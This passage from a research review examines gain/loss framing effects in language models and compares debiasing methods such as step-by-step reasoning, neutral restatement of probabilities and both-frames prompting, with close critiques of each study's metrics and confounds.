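The study measured how often each model wrongly gave each answer. The error rate for "more", for example, is the share of scenarios answered "more" among the 213 where that is wrong. When answering in one word, the models tended to repeat the word in the prompt. They rarely answered "equal" by mistake under neutral prompts, but prompts containing "equal" raised that error rate to as much as 94%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were generally less affected than the smaller models.

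Asking the models to reason in free-form text brought most error rates below 30%. The models still tended to err in the direction of the cue word, though less often. An error rate just under 30% for "more" would mean about 63 wrong answers out of 213.

The models scored lower when they had to give their reasoning and answer in separate JSON fields. But Shafiei and colleagues checked the replies by hand and found that the models had often solved the problem correctly. If person B spent more than person A and the prompt emphasised "less", a model might answer that A spent less than B. This is true, but the benchmark counts it as an error because the expected label describes B.

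Some of the apparent advantage of free-form reasoning may come from the scoring. Shafiei and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract the answers from the free-form replies, and it could have converted "A spent less" into the correct label. The JSON replies already had an answer field. Some errors in the one-word replies may have the same cause, since the labels describe the second person while the sample cue sentences are about the first. The results still suggest that reasoning step by step reduces the influence of wording, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from better reasoning.

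The result is also hard to apply to gain and loss choices. In MathComp, once the model has worked out that one person spent 28 hours and the other 32, the totals determine the answer. A leading question may have distracted the model earlier, but it doesn't change which total is larger. In the disease problem, the totals are equal, so the choice still depends on the model's preference.

In MathComp, 94 of the 300 scenarios are ties, and "equal" is an acceptable answer. In the disease problem, a model that finds a tie usually has to pick a programme anyway. Researchers could add a "no preference" option and test whether the step-by-step prompt makes that answer more common in both frames. If it does, the model may have detected the tie, and the forced choice may be creating some of the reversals.

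### Estimating payoffs before choosing

The clearest evidence about which reasoning steps help comes from a study of a different bias. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) had models play a game with eight slot machines, with average payouts from $15 to $36 in $3 increments. The machines first appeared in fixed pairs, and the prompt listed what both machines in a pair had paid in earlier rounds. The models then chose a machine from every possible pair, with the goal of winning as much money as possible.

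People who play this kind of game often favour a machine that was the better one in its original pair, even over a machine that pays more. GPT-4 Turbo did the same when told to answer without explaining its reasoning. For instance, it tended to prefer a machine paying $18 that had been paired with one paying $15 over a machine paying $21 that had been paired with one paying $24. The payouts were all in the prompt, so the model only had to average them.

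Hayes and colleagues then had the models evaluate each machine in writing before choosing. When they asked the models how much money they expected to win from each machine, the bias disappeared and the choices matched the true payoffs almost perfectly. When they asked the models to rate from 1 to 7 how negative or positive they felt about each machine, the ratings showed the same bias and the choices barely changed.

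The framing studies lack this kind of control. Both prompts made the model assess each machine and write a number before choosing, but only the dollar estimates helped, so extra text and extra attention to the options were not enough. The evidence is strongest for GPT-4 Turbo, because the other model, Llama-2-70B, had no statistically significant bias to begin with, although its choices also became much more accurate. Each model played the game 30 times per condition.

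Hayes and colleagues also removed most of GPT-4 Turbo's bias without having it write any steps, by listing each payout on its own line so that the original pairs were less obvious. For GPT-4 Turbo, this change in presentation worked about as well as asking for a calculation, but it had little effect on Llama.

*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), a larger follow-up, tested four models on five such games and again told them not to explain their choices. The bias appeared in most of the games. In an extra test with only two pairs, a later version of GPT-4 chose a machine averaging $21 over one averaging $18 in only 1 of 57 attempts. The researchers suggest that general chain-of-thought prompting might help, but they did not test it, so a benefit has been shown only for the specific request to estimate payoffs.

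There is a similar hint in work on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number mentioned beforehand. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found that telling models to restate the number before answering reduced anchoring on all five test items, but giving them more room to think did not. With so few items, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = .057).

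The payoff instruction works in the slot-machine game because one machine pays more and the model is told to maximise its winnings. In the disease problem, the same instruction would yield two equal estimates. It should help more with gain and loss problems whose options have different expected values. If the gamble had a one-half chance of saving all 600 people, it would save 300 on average, and a model that calculated this and chose the option with the higher average would take the gamble in both frames.

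Two of Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios would make a harder test, because they give the gamble a 10% to 50% chance of saving everything. The model has to choose which probability to use, and the wording could affect that choice. If it uses the midpoint, 30%, the gamble saves 180 of 600 hectares of forest on average and loses 420. The sure option saves 200 and loses 400, so it is slightly better in either wording. If the model instead assumes 30% when the options are described as gains and 50% when they are described as losses, it can do the arithmetic correctly both times and still reverse its choice.

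## Does making a model consider both frames, or restate the problem neutrally, work better?

A model asked only to reason step by step may or may not restate the problem in the other frame. Some interventions address the wording directly, and they differ in how much of the original frame remains in the model's context when it decides.

Suppose someone with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put $8,000 into a friend's startup, and mentions a 40% chance that it won't pay off. (Zhang and colleagues use almost the same question.) Someone else could ask about the same startup but mention a 60% chance that it will pay off. The table shows how each intervention changes the first question.

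| Intervention | Change to the prompt | Does the 40% sentence stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias warning | Adds "Beware of framing effects when you answer." | Yes |
| Both-frames instruction | Adds "Before advising, work out the chance that it will pay off, and weigh both." | Yes |
| Supplying both wordings | Adds "In other words, there is a 60% chance that it will pay off." | Yes |
| Neutral restatement | Replaces the sentence with "Chance of paying off: 60%. Chance of not paying off: 40%." | No |

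The warning adds no information about the startup. The both-frames instruction requires the model to work out the missing 60% itself, while supplying both wordings provides that figure. Either way, the model also reads the user's original sentence. With neutral restatement, the model gets the same text however the user phrased the question.

### Warning the model

Warnings are the easiest of these to try. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, borrowed the idea from crowdsourcing, where organisers remind annotators of their biases before they start. Their prompt asks the model to answer "while being aware of order bias", or whichever bias is at issue. They report that this made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less biased when judging which of two written answers was better. They tested the warning on six biases, such as favouring the longer answer or the one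 listed first, but not on framing.

I would not expect that success to carry over automatically.

A model warned about order bias can ignore an answer's position and still judge the whole answer. In the startup question, the model can't simply ignore the framed sentence, because it contains the only number. The model has to subtract 40 from 100 to get the figure for the other frame, and the warning doesn't include that instruction.

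Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, found that a related instruction, to evaluate the case objectively, made models change their decisions more often when a dilemma was reworded. They reworded dilemmas about ethics, medical triage, court cases and conflicting obligations, keeping the facts but stressing a different value, a nearer or more distant time, or more vivid action. None of these is a gain-loss frame. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, changed their decisions between the original and the reworded version in 22% to 32% of cases without the instruction and 51% to 53% with it. Asking for a rationale before the decision also raised the rates.

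Hwang and colleagues conclude that such prompts amplify framing sensitivity, but the results for one of the models, Mistral-7B, may have another explanation. Without the objectivity instruction, it changed its decision in 8.6% of cases when the rewording was more vivid and in 11.3% when it was an ordinary paraphrase, so vividness had no visible effect to amplify. With the instruction, the rate for vivid rewordings was 48.7%, close to the 50% expected if each decision were a coin flip. The instruction may have made the model's decisions nearly random rather than more sensitive to framing, which is no better for the user.

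Instructions of this kind do not always backfire. Hwang and colleagues' remedy adjusts the model's internal activations and adds a sentence telling it to step back from the presentation and rely on its core values. Removing that sentence raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of changed decisions from 13% to 39% for rewordings that shifted the time horizon.

### How wording changes advice

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest comparison of a both-frames instruction with neutral restatement. They wrote 240 scenarios about health care, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer disputes, in which someone is considering a consequential action. Each scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of a good outcome, and each probability has a gain, a loss and a nominally neutral version, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and score the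 risk from 1 to 5.

The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups (32.4%), but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.63%).

| Model | Any change of recommendation | Direct yes/no reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
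| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Two shifts toward caution under the loss frame made up 92% of all changes. In 1,301 groups the models went from "uncertain" under the gain frame to advising against the action, and in another 681 they went from "yes" to "uncertain". The models gave higher risk scores under the loss frame, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% but only 0.11 when it was 80%. Three annotators who didn't know which version a reply answered also rated the risk higher in replies to the loss versions (3.51) than in replies to the gain versions (3.24).

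Direct reversals might be more common if the models couldn't answer "uncertain". A system that has to approve or refuse a loan doesn't have that option, so some of the 2,111 changes into or out of "uncertain" could become reversals there. The 0.63% figure therefore applies only to advice where the model can answer "uncertain".

These scenarios also lack a sure option to set against the gamble, and their wording describes the chances of a single action. A changed recommendation is therefore closer to attribute framing than to the framing reversal in the disease problem. That would explain why loss wording pushed the models away from risk here, while it pushes people towards the gamble in the disease problem. Stating the startup's chance of failure makes only the startup look worse, whereas the loss frame in the disease problem also describes the sure option, as 400 certain deaths.

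### The instruction and the restatement compared

Zhang and colleagues tested the interventions on 32 scenarios they had not used in their development checks, each reworded to sound like a real user. They ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on every prompt, which gave 1,152 pairs of gain and loss answers per condition.

| Condition | Any change of recommendation | Direct yes/no reversal | Rise in risk score under loss frame |
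|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Both-frames instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Neutral restatement | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

Even at temperature zero, repeated answers to the same untreated prompt differed in 7.1% of comparisons. That leaves about 27 percentage points of the untreated 34.2% attributable to framing. If the instruction did not change this background disagreement, it reduced the framing effect from about 27 points to about 16, or by roughly two-fifths.

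Zhang and colleagues call the instruction "frame-robust prompting". They tell the model to identify the probabilities of both outcomes before giving advice, base its recommendation on those probabilities and the facts of the scenario, and ignore whether the wording is positive or negative. They also tell it to say if necessary information is missing, which could, for reasons unrelated to framing, change how often it answers "uncertain".

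The test may underrate such instructions because the explanation came last in the reply, so a model that answers directly couldn't write out the missing probability before giving its recommendation. Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before it replies, but GPT-4o-mini can't, and it had the largest untreated effect of the three models, at 56.5%. A fairer test would require the model to write both probabilities in the reply before its recommendation.

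Direct reversals rose from 0.52% to 1.56%, or from 6 pairs to 18, but Zhang and colleagues don't treat the increase as reliable.

### Why restatement cannot easily fail

Neutral restatement, which Zhang and colleagues call probability canonicalization, did much better, but it worked by making the two prompts identical, not by making the models less sensitive to framing. Each test prompt had a slot for the sentence about probability. In the untreated condition, the researchers filled it with either the gain sentence or the loss sentence. For the restatement, they used the same sentence in both prompts, giving the chance of a positive outcome and then the chance of no positive outcome.

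So when the models changed their recommendation in 6.7% of these pairs, they gave different answers to the same prompt, just as they had in the 7.1% of repeated trials. The result confirms that the procedure works as designed, but a model extremely sensitive to wording would also have passed, so comparing two copies of the same prompt can't show whether the model recognized that the original sentences were equivalent.

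The same point applies to a choice between a sure option and a gamble. If the model that decides sees only the restated problem, then

P(sure | frame) = Σ P(restatement | frame) × P(sure | restatement)

Unlike with step-by-step reasoning, the second factor doesn't include the frame, so the frame can affect only which restatement the model receives. If both versions of the problem always produce the same restatement, the framing gap is zero for any model.

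Occasional failures in the rewriting step leave only a small framing gap. If a model's gap is 60 points without treatment, and the rewriting step leaves the original text unchanged 5% of the time in either frame, the gap falls to 0.05 × 60 = 3 points, because the other 95% of answers contribute nothing to it. This holds only if the deciding model doesn't receive the original text. If one model rewrites the problem and then decides in the same conversation, the user's wording is still in its context, and the reduction is no longer guaranteed.

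### Giving the model room to consider the other frame

*DEFRAME* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) avoids the cramped reply format by splitting the work into four calls to the model. The model answers the question, rewrites the question in the opposite framing, uses both versions to draft a guideline for answering consistently, and then revises its first answer. Because the model still sees the original question, this is a both-frames intervention, though much more thorough than a single added instruction.

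It targets social bias. One of its examples contrasts "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men". These claims express related stereotypes, but someone could accept one and reject the other without contradiction, so they aren't strictly redescriptions of each other.

The largest improvement came on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Lim and colleagues used the questions that don't give enough information to choose between the people, so the right answer is always "Unknown". They compared how much the models' answers followed stereotypes when the questions were negative and when they were neutral or positive. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, their method cut the average bias score by 93% and the difference between the framings by 92%.

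The two percentages are probably so close because of how BBQ computes its bias score. It multiplies how lopsided a model's answers are by the model's error rate, so a model that always answers "Unknown" scores zero under both framings. A method that made models answer "Unknown" more often would shrink both the bias score and the difference between framings, even if the remaining mistakes were as lopsided as before. The disease problem has no equivalent option.

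Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time, which gives a better idea of what considering the other framing contributes. These are the sizes of the difference between framings for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Steps included | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Guideline and revision | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Opposite framing, guideline and revision | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

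The opposite framing removed nearly all of what remained after the other steps on the disability questions, but it made almost no difference on gender and race. Asking the model to revise its answer without showing it another wording accounted for most of the improvement on disability and race. A test of both-frames prompting therefore needs a control in which the model reconsiders its answer without seeing the other frame.

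### Supplying both wordings

Chandramouli and Gernand came close to testing this intervention while studying whether models rely less on wording when they can read more about the options. After seeing a scenario, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and reliability. In the outbreak scenario, the "Benefits" card describes the sure option as guaranteeing that 200 people are saved, and the "Worst case" card lists 400 as not saved. A model that opens both cards reads about both the people saved and the people not saved, whichever frame the scenario uses.

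These are the framing gaps in percentage points, with about 120 answers per frame in each cell:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps are smaller than the same model's gap without them. But only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two meet the 10-point standard. Six of the other gaps are inconclusive, and ten are still large enough for the model to count as swayed. When the number of cards rose from two to four, the gap grew by 8 points for Qwen3 and by 30 for GPT-4o-mini.

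Two features of the design could have narrowed the gaps without making the models less sensitive to the frame. Models answered in one turn without cards but in two turns with them, first choosing which cards to open. The cards also mostly counted against the gamble. In the outbreak scenario, the gamble takes effect about two weeks late, has unknown side effects and exposes the whole population, whereas the sure option works immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects. Since the models already usually chose the sure option under gain wording, these extra reasons would mainly lead them to choose it more often under loss wording.

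The cards the models opened support the same conclusion. When it could open only two cards, GPT-4.1 opened "Reliability" in 92% of runs and "Worst case" in 89%, but "Benefits" in only 12%. Even if it had opened "Benefits" only in loss-worded scenarios, it would have read that card in only about a quarter of those runs. Yet its rate of choosing the sure option under loss wording rose from 38% to 89%. Most of that rise must have come from something other than reading what the sure option would save.

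GPT-4o-mini shows the opposite pattern. With a limit of four, it opened "Worst case" in 95% of runs and "Benefits" in 86%, so it opened both in at least 81%. Its gap was still 66 points, so having both descriptions in the prompt wasn't enough to eliminate it. Similarly, people who see both versions of the disease problem can still feel drawn to opposite answers.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario described in terms of deaths. When Chandramouli and Gernand excluded the outbreak topic, both models' gaps with cards were 3 points or less.

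They also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. The gap was 19 points when students opened no cards or one, −4 points when they opened two or three, and 6 points when they opened all four. This doesn't show that the cards helped, because the students chose how many to open and answered both gain-worded scenarios before the loss-worded ones, which covered different topics. They also opened fewer cards as they went on, possibly from fatigue.

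A direct test would add one sentence to each version, stating only the complementary outcome, and keep the prompt format the same. Both versions would then contain "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" and differ only in the order of the two statements, so any remaining gap would be an effect of that order.

### Who does the rewriting

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the researchers knew which sentence to replace and had the right numbers. Real users mention probabilities in the middle of long messages, so a working system would need a model to find and rewrite them. Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues had already proposed a similar method, called self-help, in *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024). The model rewrites a biased prompt before answering it. Self-help is part of a framework for measuring and reducing bias in high-stakes decisions, which includes 13,465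 prompts. Their framing test varied whether a question was about accepting or rejecting, so it doesn't show how well self-help handles gain and loss framing.

*Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) criticises self-help for rewriting the prompt once without first diagnosing the bias, and reports that it works poorly when a prompt contains several biases. In the paper's alternative, the model decides whether the prompt is biased, identifies the kind of bias and rewrites the prompt to remove it, repeating these steps as needed.

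A model asked to restate a gain or loss problem neutrally can easily keep the original frame. It might turn "400 people will die" into "this programme results in 400 deaths", which sounds more neutral but still mentions only the deaths. If it also restates the gain version only in terms of the 200 survivors, the decision-maker still sees a loss frame in one version and a gain frame in the other.

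Before any model makes a decision, researchers can check whether a neutral rewrite removes the frame. They would have the model rewrite the gain and loss versions in separate conversations and count how often the results match word for word. If they match 95% of the time, the framing gap on that problem can't exceed 5 percentage points, whichever model decides, because the frame can affect the choice only when the rewrites differ. A low match rate is less informative, since two rewrites can differ in ways that don't matter.

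### What a standard form leaves out

Restating a problem neutrally has to settle details that the original left open. For example, a restatement of the disease problem that gives 200 survivors and 400 deaths rules out reading "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If the speaker meant exactly 200, the restatement clarifies the problem. Otherwise, it makes the two versions agree by changing the facts in one of them.

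The user's wording may also be a clue to their preferences. Someone who asks about a 40% chance of failure may be more worried about losing the $8,000 than someone who mentions a 60% chance of success, so an adviser could reasonably be more cautious with the first person. Zhang and colleagues accept that advice may sometimes vary for good reason when a prompt doesn't state the user's preferences. Restating the problem neutrally removes this clue along with the bias. A system could instead ask the user how much the loss would matter and include the answer with the restated probabilities.

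Even the standard sentence has to put one outcome first, and Zhang and colleagues' version begins with the chance of a positive one. Their results show how closely the models' answers agreed, but not whether the advice was closer to what the models gave under gain wording or under loss wording. Swapping the two halves of the sentence would show whether the advice depends on their order.

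## Do models trained to reason still reverse their choices?

Ge and colleagues found that models trained to reason come much closer than conversational models to maximising expected value on simple gambles for money. They also conclude that reasoning models are insensitive to gain-loss framing, which would make switching models the simplest of the remedies. But their loss versions are reflections, which turn gains into losses instead of describing the same outcomes differently. On the one pair that includes a sure option, a model would get the highest possible consistency score for taking the sure gain and gambling on the loss, and zero for taking the sure option both times.

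### Three pairs of gambles

The whole comparison rests on three pairs of options:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

The loss versions keep the numbers but turn the amounts into losses, so option A in the second pair becomes an 80% chance of losing $5,000. Ge and colleagues based the pairs loosely on classic experiments but changed the figures to make it less likely that a model had memorised the answers.

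They presented each pair either as stated odds or as a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same odds. They also swapped the order of the options and used three instructions about explaining the choice, which made 324 questions per model. Each model answered every question ten times. The 20 models included seven commercial or otherwise widely used models, seven open-weight models and six intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. 360 people in the United States also chose from the same pairs.

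The researchers recorded how often each model chose a given option in each question, then correlated these rates with the choices of a hypothetical agent that always maximises expected value. Among the seven widely used models, the three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1. The other four (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were all below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, though the pairs resemble problems that psychologists designed to draw people away from expected value.

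The reasoning models also resembled one another, as did the conversational models. Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically 0.6 or lower between the groups. Changing the opening words of the prompt didn't remove this split. Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers when the options swapped places, while the conversational models' answers often depended on which option came first.

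The near-tie in the first pair makes the result more impressive, because choosing correctly for the right reason requires noticing a difference of 36 cents in expected value. A model could also get that pair right by always choosing the bigger prize, but it would then get the third pair wrong. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that these models follow expected value, or something close to it, when they are given the odds.

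When given payoff histories, every model made choices that were further from expected value and closer to people's choices. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for nearly all the open-weight models, including those trained to reason. Some change is reasonable, since 20 random payoffs can easily make the worse option look better. But the shift suggests that the reasoning models' advantage depends partly on having the odds stated, and many real questions don't state them.

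### What the explanation prompts changed

Under the three instructions, models had to answer with only the letter A or B, the letter plus one brief sentence of explanation, or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. Most models' choices were closer to expected value with the one-sentence explanation than with the letter alone. The mathematical explanation often moved choices part of the way back. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, and its choices were further from expected value with either kind of explanation than with the letter alone.

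More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern as the conversational models. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think, changed significantly only when the prompt asked for mathematics.

Oddly, asking for mathematics made choices less mathematical. Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models, without training in mathematical reasoning, may just become wordier. The order of the reply could also matter. The instructions all mention the letter first, and none requires an explanation before the choice. If a model wrote "B" and then its calculation, any change must have come from the wording of the instruction. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it.

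The experiment therefore does not test chain-of-thought prompting, even though one instruction asks for mathematics. It also measures how closely choices follow expected value, not whether an explanation narrows a framing gap. A model could move closer to expected value on these three pairs and still reverse its choice on the disease problem, where the options have equal expected values.

### Which part of the training matters

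GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the open-weight models provide a better comparison. Three of them come in a conversational and a reasoning version of the same size. Ge and colleagues summarised each version's choices with a form of prospect theory that includes two measures of decisiveness, one for gains and one for losses. Near zero, the model is flipping a coin. At 1,000, the highest value the fit allowed, it nearly always takes the option it values more. With stated odds, the fitted values were:

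| Model family | Conversational: gains | Conversational: losses | Reasoning: gains | Reasoning: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The conversational Qwen models chose almost at random when the amounts were losses, but the reasoning versions did not. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference. The reasoning models' advantage again shrank when the options were shown as histories of payoffs. The decisiveness of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reasoning version in the first row, fell to 7 for gains and below 1 for losses.

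In the Olmo checkpoints, the difference is already present after the supervised stage, in which the developers fine-tune the model on worked examples. They then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally use reinforcement learning. With stated odds, Olmo-3-7B-Think was at 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses after the supervised stage. Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect of the later stages and suggest that the supervised stage may be the main source of the difference.

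Their figures for payoff histories fit that suggestion less well. The same model's decisiveness was 22 for gains and 11 for losses after the supervised stage, then jumped to 1,000 and 824 after the next stage. Worked examples may have taught the model to compare stated odds, but not to extract odds from a list of payoffs.

The conversational Olmo-3-7B was built on the reasoning model's supervised checkpoint, so it had already seen the worked examples before its developers tuned it for conversation. Yet it ended up in the conversational group. If training on those examples had simply taught the model to prefer the higher expected value, we might expect some of that preference to survive the later tuning. A plausible alternative is that the model must write out its reasoning to benefit, and that the later tuning made it stop. Running the finished reasoning model with its reasoning suppressed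 would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the consistency score measures

The claim about framing rests on a measure that Ge and colleagues call frame consistency. Let G be the probability that a model chooses a particular option in the gain version, and L the probability that it chooses the same option in the loss version. The score is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |G − (1 − L)|

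where the average runs over the different questions. A pair gets the maximum score of 1 when G and 1 − L are equal, which means that the model prefers an option as a gain exactly as often as it rejects that option as a loss. The score doesn't depend on which of the two options the researcher chooses to track.

For an expected-value maximiser, this is the right thing to check. In the second pair, such an agent takes the gamble when it can win, because $4,000 on average is more than $3,500. When the same amounts are losses, it accepts the sure loss of $3,500, because the gamble loses $4,000 on average. If we track the sure option, G is 0 and L is 1, and the score is 1. But other ways of choosing get the same score:

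| Way of choosing in the second pair | Gain version | Loss version | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | Gamble | Sure loss | 1 |
| Usual human pattern | Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Flip a coin | 50% each | 50% each | 1 |
| Always take the sure option | Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |
| Always gamble | Gamble | Gamble | 0 |

Prospect theory was designed to explain the pattern in the second row. Someone with this pattern takes the sure $3,500, giving up $500 on average for safety, then gives up another $500 on average to avoid a sure loss. These choices count as perfectly consistent under the score.

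The fourth row gets zero even though the choices in it are coherent. Suppose a cautious person has $6,000 in savings. In the gain version, they would rather have $9,500 for certain than an 80% chance of $11,000 and a 20% chance of keeping $6,000. In the loss version, they would rather keep $2,500 for certain than face an 80% chance of ending up with $1,000. Caution explains both choices, and they wouldn't change either one if someone described the same final amounts in different words, so they satisfy description invariance.

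The formula could also explain why, by Ge and colleagues' measure, gain-loss framing affected people considerably less than it affected conversational models, a result they call surprising. In their fitted model, people choose almost randomly in the loss version. If half the people choose each option there, the score for that pair can't fall below 0.5, and it approaches 1 if people are also evenly divided in the gain version. A group whose members disagree can therefore look resistant to framing, even if framing strongly affects each member.

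The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models in this experiment, which may partly explain their low scores. A model that always chooses the first option scores zero if we calculate the score separately for each order, as the formula seems to require, because it chooses the same option in the gain and loss versions. If we average the two orders before applying the formula, the same model scores 1, because it appears to choose each option half the time. Neither score reflects how the model responds to gains and losses.

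Applying the formula to a genuine redescription, such as the original disease problem, makes the mismatch clearer. Respondents had a 50-point framing gap, yet their score is 1 − |0.72 − (1 − 0.22)| = 0.94, almost perfect consistency. If 72% had chosen the sure option under both wordings, the score would have fallen to 0.56.

### Testing the same gamble in different words

Adding starting money, as Tversky and Kahneman did in their money problem, turns the second pair into a test of description invariance. The gain frame is still a choice between $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of $5,000. In the loss frame, the model first receives $5,000, then chooses between losing $1,500 for certain and a 20% chance of losing all $5,000. In both frames, the sure option leaves the model with $3,500, and the gamble leaves it with an 80% chance of $5,000 and a 20% chance of nothing.

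A model that maximises expected value over final amounts would take the gamble in both frames. The high correlations with expected value are a reason to think that GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 would pass this test. They are much better evidence than the models' frame consistency, which doesn't distinguish expected-value maximisers from people with the usual human pattern. But to pass, a model would have to include the starting money in its calculation, which many people in the original money problem apparently didn't do. Ge and colleagues' loss versions didn't require this step because they started from zero.

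The three pairs also leave some doubt about how the reasoning models treat risk. In the fitted model, a risk parameter of 1 means neutrality, and lower values mean more caution about gains. The best estimate for GPT-5.1 is 0.87, but the 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35 and doesn't include that estimate, probably because different attitudes to risk produce the same choices on these few pairs. GPT-5.1 may be neutral, slightly cautious or slightly bold, and these attitudes could lead to different choices if the options were closer in value.

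An early experiment with GPT-3 shows what a redescription test with varied numbers looks like. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) extended the disease problem by changing the population and the chance of saving everyone. It described outcomes in terms of people saved or people dying, and also varied the order and letter of the options so that neither could produce a false framing effect. Converting its results to the share choosing the sure option gives:

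| Chance of saving everyone | Gain frame | Loss frame | Framing gap (points) | Frame consistency formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 88.7% | 40.0% | 48.7 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 78.1% | 53.1% | 25.0 | 0.69 |
| Above 50% | 15.6% | 6.2% | 9.4 | 0.22 |

The last column applies Ge and colleagues' formula to these averages, and its values are lowest where the wording mattered least. When the chance of success was above 50%, GPT-3 nearly always gambled in both frames, which the formula treats as inconsistency. Varying the numbers shows that GPT-3's small gap in the last row came from a strong preference for the gamble rather than general resistance to framing. The experiment provides little evidence about current models, but the same design would work well for a reasoning model.

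### Problems with a correct answer

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that reasoning helps models convert one wording into another. The study tested 45 models on eight biases, giving each model 3,750 prompts built from templates to test framing. In the paper's example, the user has to choose between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, because an 11% mortality rate means an 89% success rate, but the second surgeon's number sounds more reassuring.

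The surgeons have different records, so this isn't a redescription either. But the model does have to restate one figure in the terms of the other, which people seldom do with the disease problem. Knipper and colleagues report the share of answers that did not show the bias. On framing, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 0.82, and the conversational Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.60.

They also tested six distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. These are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on text written by the full R1, so they are not the model Ge and colleagues used. The next table compares each one with a conversational model of the same family and size. It also gives scores on prospect-theory items, which ask the model to choose between options such as a sure 100 coins and a gamble worth 150 on average.

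| Family and size | Framing: distilled | Framing: conversational | Prospect theory: distilled | Prospect theory: conversational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Llama 8B | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Llama 70B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

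The distilled models score about 26 points higher on framing on average, though the difference nearly disappears at 70 billion parameters. This fits the suggestion from the Olmo checkpoints that worked examples may be enough, because distillation also trains a model on examples of reasoning. More detailed prompts, some of which asked the model to be objective, made much less difference. They raised the average framing score across all 45 models from 0.47 with the simplest prompts to at most 0.56.

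The distilled models' average lead is only about 7 points on the prospect-theory items, which are closer to the disease problem because they offer a sure option and a gamble. The small lead makes sense if training to reason mainly helps with calculations that settle the answer. Subtracting 11 from 100 settles which surgeon has the better record, but someone can work out that a gamble is worth 150 coins on average and still reasonably prefer a sure 100. Knipper and colleagues nevertheless count choosing the sure option as biased.

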